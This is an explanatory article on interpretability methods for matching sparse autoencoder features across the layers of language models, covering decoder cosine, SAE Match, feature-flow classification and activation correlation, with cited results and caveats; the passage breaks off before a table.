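# Tracing sparse autoencoder features across the layers of a language model: similarity measures and random-feature controls

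## Features, layers and what a lineage claims

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. One of their standard tools for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to rebuild the model's internal activations from a small number of recognisable parts, called features. One feature might fire on the names of Baltic countries, another on the word "lamb". Language models have many layers, and researchers usually train a separate SAE for each one, so nothing in the SAEs themselves connects a feature at one layer with a feature at the next.

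Feature tracing tries to supply the connection. A claimed match between a feature at one layer and a feature at another is a link, and a chain of links through successive layers is a lineage. (In *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), "feature lineage" means a chain across the checkpoints of a training run, which is a different thing from a chain through the depth of a finished model.)

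### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector that depends on the token, and every layer then adds something to it. Write $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

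Here $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention, which brings in information from other tokens in the passage, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. In the form that *MoRFI* (2026) gives, attention reads a normalised copy of $h_{\ell-1}$ and adds its output to the stream, and the MLP then reads a normalised copy of that sum. Because both only add to the stream, a layer can erase what an earlier layer wrote only by adding its negative. Rearranging the equation gives the layer's whole contribution, $a_\ell + m_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses to quantify what each layer adds.

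An SAE can be trained on activations from any of several points in a layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. A lineage normally links features in the residual-stream SAEs. The attention and MLP SAEs help show where a feature came from.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

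An SAE takes a stream vector $h$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The vector $z$ has one entry per feature, almost all of them zero for any given token, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary, which has many more features than the stream has dimensions. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-2 small SAEs, where the stream has 768 dimensions and each dictionary has 24,576 features.

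Each feature $i$ has an encoder and a decoder direction. The encoder is row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$. Its dot product with $h$, plus a bias, gives the feature a score, which the rule $\sigma$ turns into an activation $z_i$. The decoder direction $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the feature adds this vector, scaled by $z_i$, to the reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues rescale every column to length one after each training update, so that $d_i$ holds only a direction and $z_i$ holds the strength.

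Two versions of $\sigma$ matter for tracing. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, a variant, keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, leaves scores above it unchanged and sets scores below it to zero, so whether a feature fires depends only on its own score. Under TopK, a feature can stop firing because $K$ others scored higher, even though the stream contains as much of its direction as before.

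The SAE is separate from the model, which runs the same way whether or not anyone has trained one. A feature describes part of the residual stream, so saying that one feature "causes" another is shorthand for a claim about the parts of the stream that those features describe.

### Why matching is needed at all

A feature's number has no meaning outside its own SAE. Suppose features 7 and 12 of a trained SAE are swapped by exchanging their rows in $W_{\text{enc}}$, their biases and thresholds, and their columns in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction and the number of active features stay the same, so the training loss does too. This holds for any reordering, and a dictionary of $M$ features has $M!$ possible orderings. Which one a training run produces depends on its random starting weights.

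Suppose a twelve-layer model has an SAE with 16,384 features at every layer, and feature 4102 at layer 5 fires on the word "panic" in phrases such as "don't panic", "panic spread through the crowd" and "the bank panic of 1907". Feature 4102 at layer 6 might fire on semicolons. If layer 6 has its own panic feature, say number 11730, researchers have to find it by comparing features across the two layers. They can compare the features' decoder directions (decoder cosine), the tokens on which they fire (activation correlation) or the passages that activate them most strongly (top-context overlap).

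Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) describe a real counterpart to this example in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They followed a panic feature through layers 0 to 5 of GPT-2 small, where its index numbers were 21891, 19235, 20272, 18762, 17895 and 21017. Each layer has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible feature pairs between two adjacent layers.

Scrambled numbering would be a fairly mild problem if both dictionaries held the same features in a different order. A permutation matrix, one of the alignment tools that Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, describe, would then undo it. But such a matrix gives every feature exactly one partner whether or not a real partner exists, and separate training runs offer no guarantee that one does. (Training a single SAE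 on several layers at once gives the layers a common numbering, with difficulties of its own.)

### Three claims of rising strength

"Feature 4102 at layer 5 continues as feature 11730 at layer 6" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest reading is that the two features resemble each other, in that they write similar directions or fire on mostly the same tokens. A similarity score is evidence for this if it is reported with a null distribution, which consists of the scores the same procedure gives when there is no real link to find. A cosine of 0.6 means little without knowing what cosine an arbitrary feature reaches when it is also matched to the best of 16,384 candidates.

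A stronger reading is that the later feature carries the same information onward. The part of the stream that feature 4102 describes at layer 5 is still present at layer 6, where feature 11730 describes it. Resemblance does not establish this, because layer 6 could have written a new panic signal, for instance by copying it from an earlier occurrence of the word. Supporting this reading requires showing that the two features agree on text not used to find the match, along with some evidence of where the signal came from. Laptev and colleagues look for its origin by comparing a feature with the SAE features of the layer's input, attention output and MLP output. A close match in the input, with none in the other two, suggests that the feature came through the stream unchanged.

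The strongest reading of a lineage is that feature 11730 fires because feature 4102 did. Balcells and colleagues state explicitly that none of their similarity measures can show this. Both features are tied to the word "panic", so they may simply be responding to its embedding, which enters the residual stream before any layer has run.

A little algebra shows what a causal test has to measure. Let $e_j$ be the encoder row of the later feature $j$. The earlier feature $i$ accounts for a piece $z_i d_i$ of the stream, and since the next layer only adds to the stream, that piece contributes

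$$z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

directly to feature $j$'s score. The rest of the score comes from other features, from whatever the earlier SAE failed to reconstruct, and from the new attention and MLP outputs, which may themselves depend on $z_i d_i$. The direct term can be read off the weights. The total effect cannot, and to get it a researcher has to subtract $z_i d_i$ from the stream, run the rest of the model again and see whether feature $j$ weakens by more than it does when some comparable feature loses its contribution. This is ablation.

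The second claim can be true when the third is false. Information may pass onward, yet the later feature may survive the ablation because other features at the earlier layer held the same information. Cho and colleagues saw this kind of redundancy within a layer. They removed features that fire on a single word, then read word predictions directly off the residual stream at the same layer. The word stayed within twice its original rank for 96–98% of the features with SAEs from the LlamaScope family, and for 62–71% with SAEs from the GemmaScope family on two Gemma 2 models.

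A feature can also drive a later feature without becoming it. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found a layer-2 feature for Estonia that almost never fired unless two layer-1 features had also fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names with a focus on Estonia. Even if ablation showed that both drive the Estonia feature, that would not mean that either had become it. A causal result supports a lineage only when we already have good reason to think that the two features represent the same thing.

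### Neighbouring layers look alike anyway

Resemblance is the cheapest of the three claims because the architecture supplies a good deal of it for free. Let $x$ be the stream before a layer and $v$ the layer's total update. If $v$ is a third as long as $x$ and at right angles to it, the cosine between the old stream and the new one is $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/9}$, or about 0.95. *GatePrune* (2025) derives a general approximation for small updates,

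$$1 - \cos(x,\,x+v) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{2\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

so the shortfall from 1 shrinks with the square of the update's relative size. The same derivation exposes a blind spot. An update parallel to $x$ changes the length of the stream and leaves the angle alone, so cosine misses it entirely.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured these cosines over 10 million tokens in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They first subtracted each layer's mean vector, because an offset common to all tokens would raise every cosine. On their scale, 1 means that a layer left the information at a token unchanged, and 0 means that the vectors before and after it are orthogonal. Activations at adjacent layers were relatively similar, and the mean cosine rose with model size. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning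 via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between successive layers in a later part of the network, from layer 23 to 28.

The baseline similarity between layers also changes with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) likewise finds that the first few and the final layers contribute far more than those in between. A similarity score between layers 20 and 21 may therefore be routine even if it would be unusually high between layers 1 and 2.

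What does this do to matching? Pick any direction $u$ and read the stream along it at two adjacent layers:

$$u \cdot h_{\ell+1} = u \cdot h_\ell + u \cdot (a_{\ell+1} + m_{\ell+1}).$$

When the last term is small, the two readings agree closely for a random $u$ as well as for the panic direction. This is the basic reason for running randomly drawn features through the same procedure as the feature under study.

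Content carried forward between layers affects the dictionaries that SAEs learn. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from one layer's activations to a later layer's in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. The map explained a large fraction of the later layer's variance, though in Gemma this fraction fell as the distance between the layers grew. The researchers argue that separately trained SAEs spend capacity relearning this predictable part. If so, there should be real counterparts to find when tracing features across layers.

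An additive stream makes counterparts plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular feature has one. Lawson and colleagues took an SAE trained on layer 0 of Pythia-70m, which left 6.7% of the variance unexplained on its own layer, and applied it to layer 1. There it left 38.0% unexplained, against 10.1% for layer 1's own SAE. Pythia-70m has only six layers, so each does a large share of the computation, and the mismatch should be smaller in larger models. Outside language, though, it can be extreme. In a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2–3% of features at any layer matched a feature at the adjacent layer by decoder direction.

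### Passed on, changed, newly formed, gone

Tracing features from layer 5 to layer 6 involves distinguishing four outcomes. The panic feature may be passed on, so that feature 11730 fires on the same tokens and writes nearly the same direction. It may have changed, so that the most similar feature at layer 6 fires only on financial panics, for example, or also on "alarm" and "dread". A feature at layer 6 may be new, as when attention moves information about "bank" to the word "panic" and a feature for financial crises appears that had no counterpart at layer 5. Or the panic feature may be gone, with no similar feature at layer 6.

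Published schemes classify features slightly differently. Balcells and colleagues describe features as passing through, appearing or disappearing. Laptev and colleagues start from a feature in the later layer and look back. They call it "translated" if it matches only the layer's input, "processed" if it matches the input and also the attention or MLP output, and "newborn" if it matches one of those outputs but not the input. Features that match none of these remain unexplained. Looking back suits tracing where a feature came from, but finding features that have disappeared requires matching forward, because they are absent from the later layer.

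The number of features under each heading depends heavily on the similarity measure and the cutoff, so a percentage of features that "vanish" means little unless both are stated. Balcells and colleagues required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 and found that more than half of GPT-2 small's features disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later ones. Cho and colleagues used the same family of SAEs on the same model but required only a decoder cosine of 0.3. By that standard, 86.8% of layer-0 features had no close match at layer 1, but only 16.0% of layer-1 features lacked one at layer 2. In Gemma-2-2B, the shares were 82.8% and 51.9% for the first two steps and under 5% at later steps.

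The panic feature in GPT-2 small correlated at 0.97 with its successor across the same step where most features lost their directional match. This may be because a feature can keep firing on the same word while the direction it writes changes. Panic is also a favourable case, because Cho and colleagues found that features tied to a single word persist across layers more strongly than features with mixed meanings.

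Verbal labels are a poor guide to whether a feature has changed. The automatic label on the real panic feature was "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 and "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4, even though the correlation from each layer to the next never fell below 0.96. GPT-3.5 wrote those labels from the tokens that activated each feature most, and Balcells and colleagues found that it made several mistakes.

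When a feature disappears from one layer to the next, the model may have stopped representing its content, or the next layer's SAE may merely lack a feature for it. In the second case, the content should appear in that SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues projected the next layer's error onto the directions of features that had disappeared and found no sign of them. They suggest that such features may have split or merged with others. Their SAEs used a plain ReLU, which doesn't limit how many features can be active at once. The check would be worth repeating with a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations, because a feature excluded by that limit would also leave its content in the error.

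## Decoder cosine: comparing the directions features write

Decoder cosine is the cheapest way to propose a link, because it needs nothing but the weights of the two SAEs. Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of feature $i$ at one layer and $d'_j$ the decoder direction of feature $j$ at the next. Their cosine is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}.$$

The decoder cosine equals 1 when the two features write in the same direction, 0 when their directions are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. If both SAEs keep their decoder columns at length one, the denominator is 1, and a single matrix product gives every cosine between the two dictionaries.

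### Choosing a partner

The usual matching step takes the most similar direction at the other layer:

$$j^*(i) = \arg\max_j\, c_{ij}.$$

To trace the panic feature (feature 4102 at layer 5) into layer 6, a researcher computes the cosine between its decoder direction and each of the 16,384 decoder directions at layer 6, then selects the feature with the largest cosine. This rule always returns a match, even if it is a poor one, and it can match several layer 5 features to the same layer 6 feature (many-to-one matching).

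One-to-one matching forbids sharing. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ of the later dictionary that makes the total $\sum_i c_{i\,\pi(i)}$ as large as possible. This is the linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly without trying every ordering. Because it maximises the total, it can take a feature away from its best match. Suppose two earlier features, A and B, have these cosines with two later ones:

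| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with X. The one-to-one assignment pairs A with Y and B with X because their cosines total 1.4, compared with 1.0 for pairing A with X and B with Y. It therefore doesn't match A with X, even though they are the closest pair in the table.

If A and B merged into X, the one-to-one rule hides the merger by matching X to only one of them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit of SAE features, kept nearest-neighbour matching for a similar reason. When two features have the same nearest neighbour, the collision is information about the dictionary, and a one-to-one assignment would remove it.

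Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching often agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds, and the vast majority of features had the same cosine under either rule. Laptev and colleagues tested both rules across layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They encoded the residual stream with the layer 14 SAE, mapped the active features to their layer 15 matches, and decoded them with the layer 15 SAE. The result explained more of layer 15's variance with nearest-neighbour matching than with one-to-one matching.

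### SAE Match: squared error with folded thresholds

The one-to-one approach came first. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a method called SAE Match, which reorders one layer's features to minimise the squared difference between the two SAEs' weights. For decoder directions of length one this is the same as maximising cosine, since

$$\lVert d_i - d'_j\rVert^2 = 2 - 2c_{ij}.$$

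SAE Match differs from other methods in how it treats scale. It uses the firing thresholds $\theta_i$ of JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models. Residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth. Because decoder columns have a fixed length, feature activations have to grow instead, and Balagansky and colleagues found that the average threshold rises with the length of the residual stream vectors. Two features from different depths can therefore contribute on quite different scales even though their decoder columns both have unit length.

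Parameter folding moves that scale into the weights. It divides feature $i$'s encoder row and bias by $\theta_i$, multiplies its decoder column by $\theta_i$ and resets the threshold to 1, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For example, a feature with threshold 4 and activation 10 adds $10\,d_i$ to the reconstruction. After folding, its activation is 2.5 and its decoder column is $4\,d_i$, so it still adds $10\,d_i$.

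The error between two folded decoder columns is

$$\lVert \theta_i d_i - \theta'_j d'_j\rVert^2 = \theta_i^2 + \theta_j'^2 - 2\,\theta_i\theta'_j\,c_{ij}.$$

A one-to-one matching uses every feature exactly once, so the sum of the squared terms is the same for every matching. Minimising the error on the decoder side therefore means maximising $\sum_i \theta_i\,\theta'_{\pi(i)}\,c_{i\,\pi(i)}$. This is the cosine total with each pair weighted by the product of the two features' thresholds, so features with high thresholds have more influence on the matching.

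Uniform growth of the stream therefore cannot change the decoder-only assignment, because it multiplies every term by the same factor. Growth matters when someone uses the match to carry activations from one layer to the next. If the partner of the feature above has a threshold of 6, copying the raw activation gives a contribution of length 10, while copying the folded activation gives $2.5 \times 6 = 15$, which grows with the stream. Growth also matters when encoder and decoder errors are added together, as in the full SAE Match, because folding enlarges one and shrinks the other. Laptev and colleagues found similar results in tests on layers 14 and 15. Folding helped to carry activations across, but it had almost no effect on the resulting permutation, except when they included the encoder biases.

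Balagansky and colleagues report better matches with folding. As part of their evidence, a language model compared automatic descriptions of about 1,600 pairs of matched features along 100 paths and graded each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Almost no pairs counted as the same in the early layers of Gemma 2, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. The researchers attribute this mainly to unevenness among the SAEs. The average number of active features per token ranges from 59 to 141 across layers 0 to 4, but only from 68 to 83 across layers 5 to 24. Choosing SAEs with more even counts increased the variance that matching explained.

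Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, and they think SAE Match's good results likely depend on this. The shared seed did not keep matching features at the same index, since Balagansky and colleagues found a high weight error when they left the features in their original order. But it may still have led neighbouring dictionaries to learn similar features. Laptev and colleagues also used Gemma Scope's residual-stream and MLP SAEs, so the same doubt applies to their Gemma results.

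### Reading a feature's origin from three scores

The feature-flow method of Laptev and colleagues applies nearest-neighbour cosine several times within one layer. Take a feature from the SAE on the layer's output, with decoder direction $f$, and compare it with the SAE on the previous residual stream ($R$), the one on the MLP output ($M$) and the one on the attention output ($A$). Each comparison gives a score,

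$$s^{(P)} = \max_k\,\bigl(f \cdot d_k^{(P)}\bigr), \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\},$$

where $d_k^{(P)}$ are the decoder directions of the SAE at point $P$. Which of the three scores are high decides whether the feature counts as translated, processed or newborn.

A weakness of this classification is that the researchers set a different threshold for a "high" score at each layer. In their particle-physics lineage, feature 16335 at layer 7 scores 0.82 against an MLP feature for datasets and classification but only 0.30 against a layer-6 feature for dark-matter detection. They classify it as processed, meaning that the MLP added something to an existing feature. If 0.30 counted as low, the same rule would classify it as newborn. A similar feature at layer 17 scores 0.48 against the previous stream and 0.79 against the MLP. In their experiments on promoting topics in generated text, the researchers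 cut each flow graph at layers with $s^{(R)}$ below 0.5, so either feature would have ended the lineage.

The attention score $s^{(A)}$ cannot be computed with Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The attention SAEs work on vectors of 2,048 dimensions, taken at an earlier point inside the attention block, while the residual-stream and MLP SAEs work on 2,304, and vectors of different lengths have no dot product. Equal dimensions alone wouldn't be enough, since the method also assumes that the same direction means the same thing in both spaces. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own SAEs on the attention output just before it joins the residual stream. These rarely yielded an active attention match on Gemma, whereas attention matches were prevalent with the published Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect their own training was at fault. A low $s^{(A)}$ may thus reflect a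 poor attention SAE and be weak evidence about whether attention wrote the feature.

### Checking cosine against joint firing

Cosine compares weights, so it may not agree with how features activate on real text. To check this, Laptev and colleagues drew 250 samples from each of four datasets (web pages, short synthetic stories, mathematical texts and Python code) and picked five random tokens per sample, for 5,000 tokens in all. At every layer of Gemma 2 2B, they took each residual-stream feature active on a token, found its best cosine match at each of the three earlier points, and noted which of those matches were also active on that token. This sorts each activation into one of eight groups. "From RES" means that only the match in the previous stream was active, "From MLP & ATT" means that both module matches were active but the one in the stream was not, and "From nowhere" means that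 none of the three was active.

They then compared the groups' cosine scores with Mann–Whitney U tests, which check whether values in one set tend to be larger than values in another. If cosine tracks joint firing, two groups should differ in a module's score when that module's match is active in only one of them. The tests broadly showed this. Between "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT", for instance, the attention score differed in every test, at a significance level of 0.001. But the stream score also differed in 67% of the tests and the MLP score in 72%, although the two groups do not differ in whether those matches fired. The tests support a relation between cosine and joint firing, but they don't measure the size of these differences, so they don't show that a given cosine predicts joint firing well.

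The mix of groups changes with depth. "From nowhere" and "From RES" dominate in layers 0 to 5, which the researchers describe as a high-entropy early stage. The mix is fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, "From RES" grows, while "From MLP" rises briefly around layer 18 and then declines, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features and mostly pass on old ones. Results differ somewhat between datasets in the later layers. Llama Scope divides similarly into three stretches, at layers 0–8, 9–16 and 17–31.

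The largest group on Gemma overall was "From nowhere", in which a feature was active but its best cosine matches at all three points were inactive. Laptev and colleagues attribute this to sporadic activations or matching errors. A feature's group also depends on the token. Features that appeared in "From ATT" had a 0.45 probability of also appearing in "From RES & ATT", so a few tokens are not enough to identify a feature's origin reliably.

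Some of the joint firing could also be coincidence. A match that fires on a fifth of all tokens will fire on about a fifth of the later feature's tokens even if the two are unrelated. The check included no comparison of the cosine matches with randomly chosen features of the same firing rate, so it is unclear how much of the joint firing exceeds chance.

### The same content in a different direction

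Comparing decoder directions across layers assumes that the residual stream's coordinates keep the same meaning from layer to layer. This is partly justified because each layer adds its output to the stream, so a signal that the layer doesn't change keeps its direction. But a layer can also cancel a signal and write it again along a different direction.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in an 18-layer model. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several layers at once. Each of its features has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction for every layer, so the feature is defined by when it fires, and its direction can change between layers. Most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even over layers where the feature stayed strong.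 One example feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. Decoder cosine would probably stop matching such a feature within a few layers.

The same researchers trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Features with a sizeable presence in both tended to have similar directions in the two, but the similarity varied widely and was rather low in absolute terms. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP layers pass on many features in a different direction without changing their content. That would also undermine the interpretation of $s^{(M)}$, since the MLP can pass a feature on without any close match in direction.

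According to *fmxcoders*, the activation of a standard crosscoder feature effectively depends on only one or two layers on average, even though its decoder weights spread evenly over all of them. At the remaining layers, the decoder direction may simply be the one that best predicts the residual stream when the feature fires, which could belong to other content that tends to occur alongside it. Such content may account for some of the apparent drift in crosscoder features.

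Decoder cosine can fail completely when the coordinates change between layers. If a layer rotated its whole input by a matrix $Q$, every feature would survive with direction $Qd$, but the cosine between $d$ and $Qd$ could be zero. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) demonstrates something close to this between separately trained copies of a small transformer, rather than between layers. An SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, it explained 97.6–99.0% of their variance.

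One remedy is to fit a linear map $A$ from the earlier activations to the later ones and compare $A d_i$ with $d'_j$. The affine maps of Poduval and colleagues contain such a matrix. Fitting $A$ requires data, which cosine alone does not, and the regression also picks up correlations in that data. If "panic" usually appears near "bank", the fitted map may send part of the panic direction towards banking.

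The drift between neighbouring layers may often be mild. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) follows a feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and finds features with high decoder cosine in adjacent layers. Adding the layer-28 direction to the residual stream at earlier layers also changed the model's behaviour about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. The cosines are direct evidence of stable coordinates, but the steering result is weaker evidence, because a vector added early can reach layer 28 largely intact whether or not the earlier layers use that direction themselves.

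### Directions that most features share

Drift makes true matches score too low. A direction common to most features makes false ones score too high. Suppose that every decoder direction, at both layers, contains the same unit vector $m$ with weight $\alpha$, and that the rest is specific to the feature:

$$d_i = \alpha\, m + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; r_i ,$$

with $r_i$ of length one and at right angles to $m$. Then

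$$c_{ij} = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\, r_i \cdot r'_j .$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, two features have a cosine of 0.64 even if their specific parts are orthogonal. A cosine of only 0.17 between those parts raises the overall cosine to 0.7.

Activations can crowd around one direction, a property called anisotropy. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measured it in twelve models and found values from 0.49 for Mistral 7B to 0.997 for Gemma-3 1B, out of a maximum of 1. Decoder directions do not necessarily crowd in the same way, because an SAE's decoder bias can absorb a constant offset. Averaging the decoder directions of each dictionary will show whether they do. If the average is far from zero, subtracting it (or removing its direction from every column) before computing cosines will show how many matches depended on it.

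Crowding into a subspace also widens the spread of cosines between unrelated vectors. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that what one layer adds to Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream clusters in about 500 to 800 dimensions. Random directions in the full space would have cosines with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. The researchers measured cosines between the contributions of adjacent layers on different tokens, which should be unrelated, and got a standard deviation of 0.033, which they used to set their cutoff. A cutoff for decoder cosine needs the same kind of empirical baseline, taken over best matches.

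Shared directions may also explain hubs, which are features that match many unrelated concepts. Bal took a published SAE for GPT-2 small, estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts from example sentences and found the nearest decoder direction to each. Feature 14149 was nearest to eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with absolute cosines from 0.30 to 0.70. Two other features were each nearest to five concepts. Bal leaves open whether hubs have several meanings or result from the crude way of estimating concept directions. In a lineage, a hub would make unrelated features appear to converge. Counting how many features share the same nearest match would reveal it.

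### A matching decoder with a silent encoder

Decoder cosine does not use the encoder, so two features can have a cosine of 1 even if one fires on every kind of panic and the other fires only on financial panic.

Bal's July 2026 audit measured how much the two halves can differ when the true features are known. A toy network compressed 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features each on the network's activations, one good ($K=4$) and one deliberately poor ($K=13$), and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the highest absolute cosine. A cosine of at least 0.90 counted as a recovery. Bal then presented each true feature on its own 500 times and recorded how often its match fired.

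In the final, fully repeatable run, the good SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired. The poor SAE recovered 18, of which three never fired, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9995. The audit's abstract gives a much higher share of recovered features that never fired, up to 77%. This figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matches never fired, and it counts every match, whether or not its cosine reached 0.90. The text identifies only one of those 17 as reaching 0.90.

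The near-perfect failures occurred because the toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along one axis, which is efficient when the two rarely occur together. The SAE learned a single direction for the axis. Its encoder passes only positive scores, so the SAE feature fired every time for one member of the pair and never for the other. Since Bal used absolute cosine, both members counted as recovered. Such pairs account for all five silent recoveries in the final run.

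Keeping the sign would therefore have removed every one of them, because the silent member's true cosine was close to −1. Laptev and colleagues' formula keeps the sign, so the audit's most striking cases don't apply to their method, but the other kind of failure does. Under TopK, a feature with a good decoder direction can repeatedly go unselected because other features score higher. In Bal's poor SAE, one match at a cosine of 0.924 was so close to the selection boundary that it counted as silent on one operating system and not on another.

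For matches that did fire, Bal also compared cosine with the effect of switching the SAE feature off, measured as the drop in the intended output relative to side effects on other outputs. On a log scale, the correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one, so cosine ranked matches less reliably in the poor SAE, where a check was more needed. These results come from one toy network with a single training seed per SAE, and the rates should not be expected to hold in a language model. In the GPT-2 small test, only 7 of the 83 concepts reached a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven matches never fired.

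Balagansky and colleagues found that matching features between layers 19 and 20 by encoder weights alone performed poorly, while decoder weights alone did as well as encoder and decoder weights together. One explanation, from *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), is that encoder rows act as gates and must lie nearly at right angles to typical activations to keep features inactive most of the time. Their directions therefore reflect the need for sparsity as well as the feature's content. The screen Bal recommends is a better safeguard than encoder matching and requires one pass through the encoder. It takes tokens on which the earlier feature in a link fires and counts how often the later one also fires. If the later feature never fires on those tokens, the link fails, however high its cosine.

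### What a cutoff of 0.7 means

Many studies count two features as a match when their cosine reaches a fixed cutoff, often 0.7. Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 after training two SAEs on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different seeds. The cosines of paired features formed two peaks, one for features with a close counterpart and one for features with a largely unrelated partner, and a cutoff of 0.7 separated the peaks. They counted a feature as shared only if encoder and decoder matching picked the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of features were shared.

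None of these conditions is guaranteed between layers. The SAEs describe different activations, and the directions of true counterparts may have diverged. There may not be two peaks, and if there are, the gap between them may not fall at 0.7. The right cutoff may also vary with depth. A cutoff on squared error has the same problem. Balagansky and colleagues found that the distribution of errors shifts from one pair of layers to the next, along with the scale of the weights.

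In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) adopted cosines of 0.7 and a looser 0.4 as reference values for the step from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Most of the strong causal effects they found there were between features with cosines below 0.7. A strong effect does not necessarily mean that the later feature continues the earlier one, but these results show that a low cosine should not be treated as evidence that two features are unconnected.

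## Activation correlation: comparing when features fire

Decoder cosine can link two features that never fire on the same text. Activation correlation compares when the features fire. A researcher runs text through the model, records the activation $u_t$ of the earlier feature and the activation $v_t$ of the later one at every token $t$, and correlates the two lists. This comparison doesn't use the coordinates of the residual stream, so it still works if a layer has rotated every direction. It also works between SAEs whose vectors have different dimensions, such as Gemma Scope's attention and residual-stream SAEs.

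### Four measures of joint firing

The Pearson correlation of the two lists is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2}},$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the features' mean activations. It equals 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and it is close to 0 when they are unrelated. Multiplying every activation of a feature by a constant leaves $r$ unchanged, so the growth of the residual stream with depth does no harm.

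The sums run over all tokens, including the great majority on which neither feature fires. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares feature activations across different language models, keeps the tokens where either activation is zero, because one feature firing without the other is a real difference between them. Without those tokens, two features that each fire 1,000 times but fire together on only ten tokens could reach a correlation of 1.

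The other three measures reduce each activation to on or off. Let $n_u$ and $n_v$ be the number of tokens on which the earlier and later features fire, and $n_{uv}$ the number on which both do. Then

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{uv}}{n_u+n_v-n_{uv}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{uv}}{n_v}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{uv}}{n_u}.$$

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. Necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does, and sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does. Despite their names, necessity and sufficiency measure only co-occurrence, not whether one feature causes the other to fire.

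Here are two cases on 1,000,000 tokens. The last column is the Pearson correlation of the on/off values.

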